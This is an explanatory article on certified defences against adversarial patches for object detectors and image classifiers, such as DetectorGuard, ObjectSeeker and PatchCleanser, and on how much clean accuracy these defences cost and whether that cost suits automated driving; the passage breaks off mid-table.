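# The clean-accuracy cost of certified patch defences for object detection, and whether driving can accept it

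## What do "certified" and "clean accuracy" mean for an object detector?

An object detector is a program that finds things such as people, cars and bicycles in a camera image and marks where they are. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that can make a detector miss something in plain view. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that the detector will still find certain objects, or at least raise an alert, whatever the patch shows. A defended detector usually does somewhat worse than an undefended one on clean images, meaning images that nobody has attacked. This loss matters for automated driving because nearly all the images a car's cameras take are clean.

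Much of the evidence comes from two designs. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) puts a second, attack-resistant network beside an ordinary detector and raises an alert when that network finds an object that the detector has no box for. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) runs an ordinary detector on many partly masked copies of the image and pools the boxes.

### From boxes to average precision

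A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the detector picks a confidence threshold, and the program discards every box below it. Scoring the remaining boxes means comparing them with the boxes that human annotators drew around the real objects.

A predicted box counts as correct if its label matches and it overlaps an annotator's box well enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In both defence papers, the IoU must exceed 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the prediction passes. At 14 pixels off, the IoU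 falls to 0.48 and the prediction fails. The predicted box then counts as a false positive, and the pedestrian, now without a correct box, counts as a false negative, or missed detection.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that have a correct box. Suppose a detector predicts five boxes in a street scene with four real objects (a car, a nearby pedestrian, a cyclist and a distant pedestrian).

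| Box | Label, and what is really there | Confidence | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "car", on the car | 0.95 | 0.90 | correct |
| B | "pedestrian", on the nearby pedestrian | 0.80 | 0.75 | correct |
| C | "pedestrian", on a litter bin | 0.60 | 0 | false positive |
| D | "cyclist", on the cyclist | 0.45 | 0.60 | correct |
| E | "pedestrian", loosely around the distant pedestrian | 0.25 | 0.40 | false positive |

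A threshold of 0.7 keeps only A and B. Both are correct, but the detector has missed two of the four objects, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 adds the cyclist but also the false detection of the litter bin, which makes both measures 75%. Lowering it to 0.2 adds box E, which fits too loosely to count as correct, so recall stays at 75% and precision drops to 60%.

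Average precision (AP) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It is precision averaged over recall levels, roughly the area under the precision-recall curve. In the example, precision is 100% up to a recall of 50% and 75% at the next step. No threshold reaches the last quarter of recall, so that quarter counts as zero. AP is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%. Without the litter bin it would be 75%. Real benchmarks compute AP the same way over thousands of images, class by class. A one-point drop in AP may come from missed people, extra boxes or both, and AP alone does not show which.

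For the defences discussed here, clean accuracy means AP on unattacked benchmark images at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The recurring benchmarks are PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 classes of everyday object, MS COCO, which covers 80, and KITTI, the most relevant to driving, which has 7,481 road images. Both research teams merged KITTI's labels into cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Xiang and colleagues measured the clean AP of an undefended YOLOR detector at 94.3% on VOC, 70.3% on COCO and 93.2% on KITTI.

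### The patch attack

The classic way to fool an image-recognition network is to change every pixel of the picture by a tiny amount, which is hard to do to a physical street. A patch attacker changes only one region but may change it completely. Xiang and Mittal write the attacked image as

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″

where x is the original image and p is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The term x″ stands for any content the attacker likes, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the formula returns the original picture, and inside it returns the attacker's. The ObjectSeeker formula uses 0 inside the patch and 1 outside, which swaps the two terms and changes nothing else.

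A threat model specifies which masks the attacker may use, including the number, shape, size and location of the patches. Both papers concentrate on a single patch. Xiang and Mittal use a 32 × 32 pixel square in a 416 × 416 image, about 0.6% of the area. The main ObjectSeeker experiments use a square covering 1% of the image, which would be 96 pixels on a side in a 1280 × 720 camera frame.

The formula allows a patch to have any pixel value, including colours that no printer can reproduce under street lighting, so Xiang and colleagues call their own certification over-conservative for physical attacks. But its limit on patch size can understate the physical threat. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, points out that a patch can grow in the image as the vehicle approaches. At half the distance it fills about four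 times the area, so a sticker that began inside the size limit may end up outside it.

Physical patch attacks date back to at least 2017, when, according to Xiang and Mittal, Tom Brown and co-workers fooled an image classifier by attaching a patch to a real object. The survey also describes two 2018 demonstrations by Kevin Eykholt and co-workers. In one, stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as "speed limit 45", and in the other, stickers hid the sign from object detectors. In 2019, Mark Lee and Zico Kolter hid objects with a physical patch placed far away from them, and in 2020 two teams evaded detection by wearing T-shirts with printed patterns, as Xiang and Mittal report. Lee and Kolter's result is why threat models for detectors include patches that never touch their target.

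The demonstrations against detectors were all hiding attacks, in which the detector misses an object that is there. Other patches make a detector report an object that does not exist or give a real one the wrong label. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker concentrate on hiding. Xiang and Mittal's reason is that a car can still stop if its detector mistakes another car for a pedestrian, but it cannot react to an object its detector misses. This argument is persuasive for obstacles but weaker for traffic signs, where the label carries the whole meaning. For signs, they propose passing the box to a separate robust classifier. They suggest rechecking every box in a similar way to catch invented objects, which they describe as an empirical defence. A detector certified against hiding may therefore still report a pedestrian who is not there and cause the car to brake.

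### What a certificate proves

A labelled object in an image is certified against a threat model if, for every attacked image the threat model allows, the defended detector still outputs a box that covers more than a fraction T of the object. Coverage is measured by intersection over area (IoA), which here is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the area of the true box. ObjectSeeker can also guarantee the label, whereas DetectorGuard cannot and may satisfy the condition by raising an alert instead of outputting such a box.

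Both papers set T to zero for their headline figures, so any overlap is enough. Box E in the example would pass this test, although it failed the clean one. A box around the entire image would also pass. Its IoA with the 40 × 100 pedestrian would be 1, although its IoU in a 416 × 416 image would be about 0.02.

Xiang and Mittal defend the loose standard by arguing that detecting part of a pedestrian is enough for a car to decide correctly. Xiang and colleagues accept T = 0 for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, but they suggest a larger T for a robot that must steer between obstacles and concede that a huge box gives no location. Their more cautious position is safer for driving, because steering around a pedestrian requires knowing where the pedestrian is.

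Because of the words "for all", the guarantee also holds against an attacker who has read the source code. Such an attacker can choose more effective pixels for the patch, but the proof covers every choice. A 32 × 32 colour patch has 256 to the power of 3,072 possible contents, too many for any computer to try, so the certification program goes through positions instead. That patch has about 148,000 possible positions in a 416 × 416 image, which Xiang and Mittal's network reduces to about 1,600 distinct cases. For each position, the program looks for some part of the calculation that the patch cannot affect, or can change only by a known amount. ObjectSeeker uses a copy of the image in which a mask covers the whole patch, so the detector's output on that copy is the same whatever the attacker printed.

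An empirical defence has no such proof, only evidence from the attacks people have tried. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of empirical methods against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. One method smooths out regions with unusually abrupt pixel changes, and attackers could weaken it by optimising for smoother patches. The attacks easily defeated SAC, which segments the patch and removes it. PAD, which relies on a large general-purpose segmentation model, largely withstood them, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to optimise a patch against such a complex system.

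*AdROD* (2026), a newer defence for driving, uses several generated versions of one detector. It withstood patches that its developers had optimised to hide an object from many versions at once. Results like these are evidence that a defence works, and it may go unbroken for years, but they cannot rule out that a cleverer attack will break it. A certificate rules this out for every attack within its threat model.

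A certificate guarantees nothing outside its threat model. The proof for ObjectSeeker's standard form is sound, but it assumes one patch per image. ObjectSeeker's performance fell markedly in the *DisPatch* (2025) experiments, where most images contained several patches.

Certificates also apply only to labelled test images, because the certification program needs the annotator's box and a stated patch size, and a car on the road has neither. For image classifiers, which return one label per picture, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves a further obstacle to certifying live images. Existing classifiers that recover from patches by masking check that the answer stays the same under every combination of masks. If a patch changes the answer on an image that passed this check when clean, some mask will cover the patch and restore the original answer, so the answers disagree and the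 check fails. The check can therefore never certify a live image on which a patch has changed the raw answer. MRCert avoids the problem by applying different numbers of masks to clean and patched inputs, and it reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked ImageNet images for a 16-pixel patch.

An object without a certificate may still survive an attack, because one doubtful position among the 148,000 is enough to void the certificate, even if no attacker would ever find a pattern that works there. The certified share of objects is therefore a lower limit on the share that would survive attack under the stated conditions.

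### Defences that answer and defences that abstain

DetectorGuard abstains by withholding its boxes when it raises an alert, whereas ObjectSeeker always answers. Research on classifiers makes the same distinction, using the terms certified detection and certified recovery. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines certified detection as a guarantee that the defence detects every harmful patched version of a certified image. Certified recovery guarantees that the defence returns the original answer despite the patch.

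Abstaining makes sense if somebody can take over. Xiang and Mittal have in mind a vehicle that hands control back to its driver, but a driverless car has nobody to hand over to. An attacker who cannot produce a wrong answer may also still be able to force an alert on every image, which would put the system out of action. Xiang and colleagues describe this weakness for classifiers in their survey.

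The two kinds differ less in theory than they seem to. Xiang and colleagues note that a defence could replace each alert with one box per class, each covering the entire image. That output would satisfy the IoA condition for every object in view, but a car could not use it to drive. In practice, the two kinds differ on clean images, where an alerting defence sometimes reports an attack that is not there.

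The false alert rate is the share of clean images on which this happens. A defence that always outputs predictions never raises an alert, so its rate is zero, and its AP already reflects its mistakes as extra or missing boxes. A fair comparison must also count false alerts against a defence that raises them. Xiang and Mittal do this by treating every object in a wrongly flagged image as missed. In the street scene above, a false alert would discard the good boxes on the car and the nearby pedestrian along with the bad one on the litter bin, and recall for that image would be zero. The survey, however, identifies three certified defences, two for classification and one for semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel), whose published clean accuracy left out false alerts.

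### Certified recall and the place of the patch

The standard measure of protection is certified recall, the share of all labelled objects for which the proof succeeds. It depends on the confidence threshold, because a lower threshold lets the detector find more objects that can then be considered for certification. Both papers therefore report it at a fixed recall on clean images, 80% for VOC and KITTI and 60% for COCO. ObjectSeeker, with the Swin detector, has a certified recall of 68.0% on VOC against distant patches. This means that for 68 of every 100 objects, no single 1% square patch placed far from the object can hide it.

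Certified recall can exceed clean recall because the two tests use different overlap rules, so a box like E counts as a miss on the clean test and a success on the certified one. With YOLOR on KITTI, ObjectSeeker certifies 82.3% of objects against distant patches at a clean recall of 80%. Stricter values of T lower certified recall. For distant patches on VOC, Xiang and colleagues report 58.9% at T = 0 and about 34.5% averaged over all values of T. For patches on the object, the same change lowers certified recall from 18.0% to about 4.4%.

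Results depend heavily on where the attacker can put the patch, so researchers report three cases. The two papers set different boundaries between these cases.

| Patch location | DetectorGuard's definition | ObjectSeeker's definition | ObjectSeeker's certified recall on KITTI (YOLOR, T = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-patch | all remaining positions | more than 10% of the image's height and width from the object | 82.3% |
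| Close-patch | within 8 cells of the network's internal grid, about 64 pixels | all remaining positions | 48.9% |
| Over-patch | patch wholly on the object | any patch pixel inside the object's box | 10.3% |

A patch that half covers a pedestrian is thus a close-patch for DetectorGuard and an over-patch for ObjectSeeker. This difference and the different patch sizes make it unsafe to compare figures across the two papers. A comparison should use the DetectorGuard figures in the ObjectSeeker paper, which come from a new run against the larger patch.

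The over-patch case is hard partly because so many objects are small. Xiang and Mittal report that 44.6% of KITTI objects are smaller in area than their 32 × 32 patch, and no detector can find an object that a patch covers completely. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against a patch anywhere in the image is identical to certified recall against over-patches, so the bottom row of the table measures how well the proof protects a pedestrian from an attacker who can choose where to put the patch.

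## Why does a guarantee against patches usually lower clean accuracy?

Researchers first developed most patch-certification techniques for image classifiers and later adapted them to detectors. According to the 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues, DetectorGuard took its attack-resistant network from PatchGuard, a defence for classifiers, and ObjectSeeker adapted the masking idea from other classifier defences. Scoring is also simpler for classifiers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which there is also a proof that no allowed patch can change the label. A classifier's certified accuracy can therefore never exceed its clean accuracy.

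All these defences must determine the label from parts of the image that the patch cannot affect. Because the patch could be anywhere, or absent, they have to discount some genuine evidence in every image, even clean ones. The loss of accuracy depends on how much evidence they discount and how much the classifier relies on it. The main benchmark is ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. A square patch covering 2% of such an image is about 32 pixels wide.

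### Small receptive fields

A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of features, each computed from one region of the image, called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a standard network, each receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, so even a small patch can influence most features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. They computed the label that each feature would give on its own and found that 15.3% of these local labels were wrong on clean images. A patch covering 3% of the image raised this to 56.4%, and the network's final label was then wrong for 99.1% of images.

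PatchGuard therefore uses networks with small receptive fields, which limit the number of features a patch can corrupt. Suppose the patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart (the stride). Along one axis, a field overlaps the patch if it starts anywhere between r − 1 pixels before the patch's first pixel and the patch's last pixel. That makes p + r − 1 possible starting positions, and the network uses only one position in every s. The number of corrupted features per axis is therefore at most

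w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. PatchGuard's default network on ImageNet, BagNet-17, has 17-pixel fields, a stride of 8 and a grid of 26 × 26 features. A 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most ⌈48/8⌉ = 6 features per axis, or 36 of the 676. With 33-pixel fields the limit rises to 8 per axis, or 64 features. With 483-pixel fields it exceeds the size of the grid.

Small receptive fields lower clean accuracy because they limit the context a model can use. A 17 × 17 pixel window covers about 0.6% of the image, enough for a piece of fur or a corner of a wheel. BagNet-17 adds up the evidence from such fragments without relating one part of an object to another. On ImageNette, Xiang and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 99.6% for ResNet-50, compared with 97.2%, 95.9% and 92.5% for BagNets with 33-, 17- and 9-pixel fields. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where fragments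 are more ambiguous, ResNet-50 reached 76.1% and BagNet-17 only 56.5%.

None of these networks had a defence added. With the rest of PatchGuard added to defend against 2% patches, clean accuracy was 54.6%, so lost context accounts for 19.6 of the 21.5 points between PatchGuard and ResNet-50. Smaller fields do not always give more protection. Against 2% patches on ImageNette, certified accuracy was 86.0% with 33-pixel fields, 86.7% with 17-pixel fields and 82.8% with 9-pixel fields. With 9-pixel fields, the network made too many mistakes on clean images for the tighter limit on the patch's influence to help.

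### Cautious aggregation

An ordinary network averages its features, so even a patch that corrupts only a few of them can dominate the average by making their values very large. A certified defence must therefore combine features in a way that caps the influence of any small group, including groups that no patch has corrupted.

Clipping, for example, caps every feature's score. When PatchGuard capped scores at 5, ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%, but BagNet-17's fell from 95.9% to 87.9% and BagNet-9's from 92.5% to 73.8%. In a network with small receptive fields, only a few features recognise the object, and they need large scores to outweigh all the others. Clipping reduces these scores because it cannot distinguish them from the large scores an attack produces.

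PatchGuard itself deletes features instead. For each class, it finds the w × w window of the grid with the most evidence for that class, removes it and adds up what remains. If an attacker inflates the evidence for a wrong class inside the patch, the defence deletes either that window or another with at least as much evidence, so the wrong class keeps no more evidence than it had outside the patch. The attacker can also wipe out the true class's evidence inside the patch, and the defence then deletes a second window of that evidence. An image is therefore certified if, for every patch position, the true class still wins after losing two windows while each rival loses only one.

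This deletion also happens on every clean image, but it lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Most photographs contain the same evidence several times, so losing one window rarely changes the label. On ImageNette, the deletion lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 95.0% and raised certified accuracy from zero to 86.7%. Deleting a window on only 0.7% of clean images recovered 0.3 points of clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy by 18.7 points.

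Deletion can also lower clean accuracy by removing part of the object when there is no patch. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested an older empirical defence that always removes the region it rates as most suspicious. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, it scored 45.3% on clean images, compared with 59.3% on images with a weak 5 × 5 patch attack.

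Majority voting is the simplest rule to analyse. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) blank out everything except a vertical column 19 pixels wide and classify what is left. They repeat this for all 224 starting positions and take the most common label as the prediction. By the receptive-field formula with a stride of 1, a 32-pixel patch touches at most Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 columns. In the worst case, the patch switches all 50 votes from the true label to the same rival. Each switch cuts the lead by two, so the proof requires a lead of more than 2Δ = 100 votes.

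| | "Traffic light" | "Street sign" | Other labels | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, clean | 150 | 40 | 34 | 110 |
| Image A, worst case | 100 | 90 | 34 | 10 |
| Image B, clean | 130 | 40 | 54 | 90 |
| Image B, worst case | 80 | 90 | 54 | −10 |

Image A is certified. Image B is correctly classified but gets no certificate, despite its comfortable clean lead. The rule may also be too strict for image B. If its 130 votes for "traffic light" are spread so evenly that no 50 neighbouring columns contain more than 30 of them, the patch can reduce "traffic light" only to 100 and raise "street sign" to at most 90. The true label would survive, but a rule based only on vote totals cannot certify it. PatchGuard makes the same criticism of earlier voting defences, which ignore that corrupted votes must come from neighbouring columns.

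Voting lowers clean accuracy because each vote uses less than a tenth of the image, and because a lucky guess counts as much as a confident identification. Accuracy falls most for small objects. A traffic light 20 pixels wide appears in only 38 of the 224 columns. If more than 38 of the other columns vote for the same background object, the result is wrong even without an attack.

Salman and colleagues reduced this loss by changing the network that casts the votes. With ResNet-50, voting cut clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 51.5%. With ViT-B, a vision transformer, it cut accuracy from 81.8% to 69.3%. A transformer divides the image into small squares and relates them all to one another, so it can skip the blank ones, whereas a convolutional network has to process them. Widening the columns to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy to 73.2%. It also raised the required lead to 136 votes,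 but the votes were more accurate, and certified accuracy against 2% patches stayed at about 38%. The clean accuracy of 73.2% is 8.6 points below that of the same ViT-B undefended. The team points out that it is only 3 points below an undefended ResNet-50, but that comparison is less fair.

### Training on worst-case bounds

The first certified defence against patches, by Chiang and colleagues, changed the network's training but not its structure. For a given patch position, every pixel under the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its known value. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, where pixel a lies under the patch and pixel b has the value 0.2, its output lies between −0.6 and 1.4. At the final layer, the image is certified if the lowest possible score for the true class exceeds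 the highest possible score for every other class, at every patch position.

Interval arithmetic gives ranges wider than the true ones because it treats related quantities as independent. If two units both copy the same pixel, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −1 and 1. These errors build up over the layers. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network directly on its worst-case scores, which favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. Weights that classify ordinary images well may not do this. They also dropped the usual extra training term for error on clean images, because it did not improve certification.

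Training the largest network against patches severely reduced its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from about 89% with ordinary training to 65.8% for 2 × 2 patches and 47.8% for 5 × 5 patches, which cover about 2.4% of the picture. Certified accuracy was 51.9% for the smaller patches and 30.3% for the larger ones.

An experiment with smaller networks shows that the worst-case objective itself causes much of the loss in clean accuracy. The team varied how many patch positions each training step considered, again for 5 × 5 patches. With one random position, clean accuracy was 43.6% and certified accuracy was 6.1%. With ten positions they were 38.8% and 18.6%, and with all positions 33.5% and 22.0%. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 picture, while a 32-pixel patch has more than 37,000 in an ImageNet picture. Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale that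 far, and the 2023 survey found no other patch defence that used it.

### Masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) keeps an ordinary classifier with full context and alters only the images it receives. The defence moves a blank square, called a mask, across a grid of positions on the image. Every possible patch must lie entirely under at least one mask, so if the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, this gives 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and hiding about 8% of the image.

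PatchCleanser first classifies the 36 masked copies. If all the labels are the same, it outputs that label. Otherwise, for each mask whose label differs from the majority, it adds every mask in the grid in turn as a second mask. If all the two-mask labels match the first mask's label, it outputs that label. If no mask passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

An image is certified if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The proof then takes a few steps:

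- Some mask covers the patch, so at least one of the 36 labels is right, and the attacker cannot get a unanimous wrong answer.
- A wrong dissenting label fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label.
- If the right label is in the minority, it passes the second round. Under the mask that covers the patch, what remains of the image is clean, and every second mask gives the right label.

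On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against patches covering 2% of the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same type of transformer scores 84.8% without a defence. The loss is under one percentage point because a good classifier can usually recognise a photograph with 8% of it hidden. When it does, the 36 labels agree and the defence leaves the prediction unchanged.

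PatchCleanser can misclassify a clean image when one mask hides the object that matters. For example, in a clean photograph of a dog beside a tennis ball, one mask may cover the dog. If the classifier answers "tennis ball" under that mask and under every second mask added to it, PatchCleanser outputs "tennis ball", even though the classifier answered "dog" under the other 35 masks. The guarantee requires this output because the picture could equally be of a tennis ball with an attacker's patch that looks like a dog.

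Masking mainly adds computation rather than lowering clean accuracy. A clean image needs at least 36 runs of the classifier instead of one, and a disputed image may need up to 666, the number of distinct pairs. Smaller masks hide less of the image but require more runs. With twelve masks per axis, each mask would be 48 pixels wide, and there would be 144 runs in the first round and 10,440 possible pairs. The PatchCleanser paper also describes a variant whose worst-case computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but its clean accuracy is lower.

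PatchCleanser loses more clean accuracy on road signs than on ImageNet. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested it on a German benchmark with 43 classes of sign, using patches that covered 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to 96.1% and certified only 4.8% of images. Tests on a smaller network showed why: a mask at the edge of the picture caused about 3% errors, but a mask over the centre caused 50–59%, because it could hide the digits or symbol that distinguish one sign from another. On that network, the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

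Saxena and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 on images with pairs of masks already applied, placing extra masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, but clean accuracy with the defence fell to 93.7%, 5.5 points below the normally trained network without a defence. About 1.3 points of this loss came from the new training and 4.2 from the masking procedure. The team trained each network once and tested on 2,000 images, so the exact figures may shift. Still, the loss is several times the loss on ImageNet, and these images are much closer to what a car needs to read.

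### Which losses shrank, and what paid for it

Later defences tried to reduce the computation that masking needs or to certify more images. PatchCURE (Chong Xiang and co-workers, 2024) runs the early layers of a network once, with small receptive fields, and masks the resulting features instead of the pixels, so only the later layers have to run again for each mask. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PatchCURE had a clean accuracy of 81.4% and a certified accuracy of 53.4% against 32-pixel patches, both below PatchCleanser's figures. Zhou and colleagues' own MRCert (2026), which can also certify images that already contain a patch, reached 81.3% clean accuracy and 39.5% certified accuracy.

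CertMask has much higher figures, 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified against 2% patches, but its certified figure is doubtful. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree, CertMask outputs the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but they do not prove that this decision rule is safe, and it fails in a simple case.

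This arrangement needs 1,176 masks by the paper's formula. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give the right label, as does a seventh that covers nearly all of it, and the other 1,169 give the attacker's label. The right label now appears seven times instead of six, so the rule outputs the majority label, which is the attacker's. A certificate has to rule out this case, and no measurement on masked copies of the clean image can do that. CertMask's 75.5% is therefore not a proven lower limit on accuracy under attack, unlike PatchCleanser's 62.1%. CertMask also needs more runs than PatchCleanser, 1,176 against at most 666 with a 6 × 6 grid, despite its claim to efficiency.

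The table gives ImageNet results in percent. "Undefended" means an ordinary network of comparable type, and clean accuracy is for the version that defends against 2% patches.

| Defence | Undefended | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard (2020) | 76.1 | 54.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 37-pixel columns (2021) | 81.8 | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 |
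| PatchCleanser, ViT (2021) | 84.8 | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| PatchCURE, ViT (2024) | not given | 81.4 | not given | 53.4 | not given |
| CertMask, ViT (2025), proof incomplete | 84.8 | 84.5 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| MRCert, ViT (2026) | not given | 81.3 | not given | 39.5 | not given |

The loss in clean accuracy shrank from 21.5 points with PatchGuard to 8.6 with smoothed transformers and 0.9 with PatchCleanser. Giving the classifier most of the image at once, instead of one fragment at a time, nearly removed the loss. Better classifiers explain some of the rise in clean accuracy with a defence, since undefended accuracy also rose by almost 9 points. But they don't explain why the loss became so small, because PatchCleanser lost only 0.7 points on a convolutional ResNet, from 82.3% to 81.6%.

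This required more computation. PatchGuard took 16.6 milliseconds per image, against 11.8 for an undefended ResNet-50. The smoothed ViT-B with 37-pixel columns took 58.7 seconds for a batch of 1,024 images, about 60 times as long as an undefended ViT-B. According to the survey, high-performing defences need 10 to 100 times more computation. Some of the extra computation is avoidable. Using only every tenth 19-pixel column cut the time for the batch from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds and lowered clean accuracy by one point, from 69.3% to 68.3%.

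Certified accuracy has not caught up in the same way. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 22 points below its clean accuracy because it labels some images correctly but cannot certify them. Training to close this gap brings back some of the clean loss. Lyu and colleagues cite a defence trained on more difficult masks that certifies 64.9% of images against 2% patches, 2.8 points more than PatchCleanser, but its clean accuracy is 82.4%, 1.5 points lower.

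### Is the loss inevitable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, gives the best-known argument that robustness must lower accuracy. It constructs a two-class problem with one strong feature, which indicates the right class, say, 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the class. A classifier that averages the weak features can be more than 99% accurate. But an attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount can reverse all the weak correlations at once, so that the average indicates the wrong class. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

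They proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of 1 − δ on this problem has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under attack. If p is 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real images. They measured how far apart images of different classes are in standard benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, even the closest pair differed by about 0.21 at some pixel, while the usual attack may change each pixel by only 0.031. When classes are this well separated, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those images. On this view, accuracy falls in practice because training methods fail to find such a classifier, or find one that works poorly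 on new images.

Both papers concern small changes spread over the whole image, so neither result applies directly to patches. Tsipras and colleagues' proof needs an attacker who can shift every weak feature, whereas a patch leaves most of the image alone. Patches partly reverse the roles of the features, because weak features scattered across the image mostly survive, while a strong feature in one place, such as the digits on a speed-limit sign, can vanish. When Saxena and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to manage without those digits, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points before they applied any defence, which is a small version of the same trade-off.

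Yang and colleagues' reply has a counterpart for patches. Two images of different classes conflict only if they are identical everywhere outside two patch-sized squares. One patch on each could then turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can give that picture two labels. Photographs of different scenes almost never match so closely, so a perfectly accurate and fully certified classifier exists for the images in a typical benchmark, and no general law requires a loss of clean accuracy. However, that classifier might have memorised the benchmark, so its existence is little evidence that a classifier can do as well on new images.

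For some images, certification does conflict with clean accuracy. If a patch can cover the digits on two signs that differ only in those digits, 30 and 80, it can make the signs identical, so no defence can certify both. The same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose a distant pedestrian fits entirely inside an allowed patch, and the attacker fills the patch with a picture of the pavement behind. The attacked image is then identical to a clean image of the empty street. To certify the pedestrian, the detector would have to report one in the attacked image, and therefore in the empty street too. A detector therefore cannot certify an object that the patch can cover entirely unless it also reports objects where there are none.

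Better networks, more training data and faster computers do not change this limit, which depends only on the sizes of the patch and the object. In KITTI, 44.6% of objects are smaller in area than DetectorGuard's 32 × 32 patch. The limit rules out at most that share, because some of these objects are the wrong shape for the patch to cover, such as a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall. But practical defences have difficulty even when the patch is much too small to cover the whole object, because their masks have to be larger than the patch. With a 6 × 6 grid, PatchCleanser needs masks with four times the area of a 32-pixel patch, and it can certify an image only if it predicts the right label with every pair of masks in place.

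## How does DetectorGuard exchange false alerts for a guarantee?

PatchGuard lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, where each photograph needs only one label. A detector built directly from such a classifier would probably lose more, because it has to classify every part of a street scene and also draw boxes. DetectorGuard avoids this by leaving the boxes to an ordinary detector and using the attack-resistant classifier only to check whether those boxes miss an object.

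### From image to alert

The ordinary detector, or base detector, can be any existing model. Xiang and Mittal used YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. A second network, the objectness predictor, runs on the same image and estimates where there is an object of any kind. It is a BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields, trained to recognise objects from the features inside annotators' boxes and background from the features outside them. It works in four steps:

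1. BagNet turns a 416 × 416 image into a grid of 48 × 48 cells. Each cell has a score for every object class and one for background, and negative scores become zero.
2. A window of 8 × 8 cells slides over the grid. At each position, the predictor combines the scores inside the window, class by class, and adds the result to the running totals of all 64 cells.
3. Each cell keeps its highest total for any object class and discards the label.
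4. The cell becomes 1 if this total exceeds a limit and 0 if it does not. Away from the edges, 64 windows cover each cell, and their average score has to exceed the "binarizing threshold", which is 32 for VOC, 36 for COCO and 11 for KITTI.

DetectorGuard then lays the base detector's boxes over this map of ones and zeros and sets every cell inside a box to 0. A standard clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, searches the remaining ones for dense groups. By default, a group counts only if some cell has at least 24 ones within a distance of three cells. Only 29 cells on a square grid are that close, including the cell itself, so the group must be nearly solid. DetectorGuard raises an alert if DBSCAN finds such a group. Otherwise it outputs the base detector's boxes unchanged.

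| Outcome | Base detector | Objectness map | DetectorGuard's output |
|---|---|---|---|
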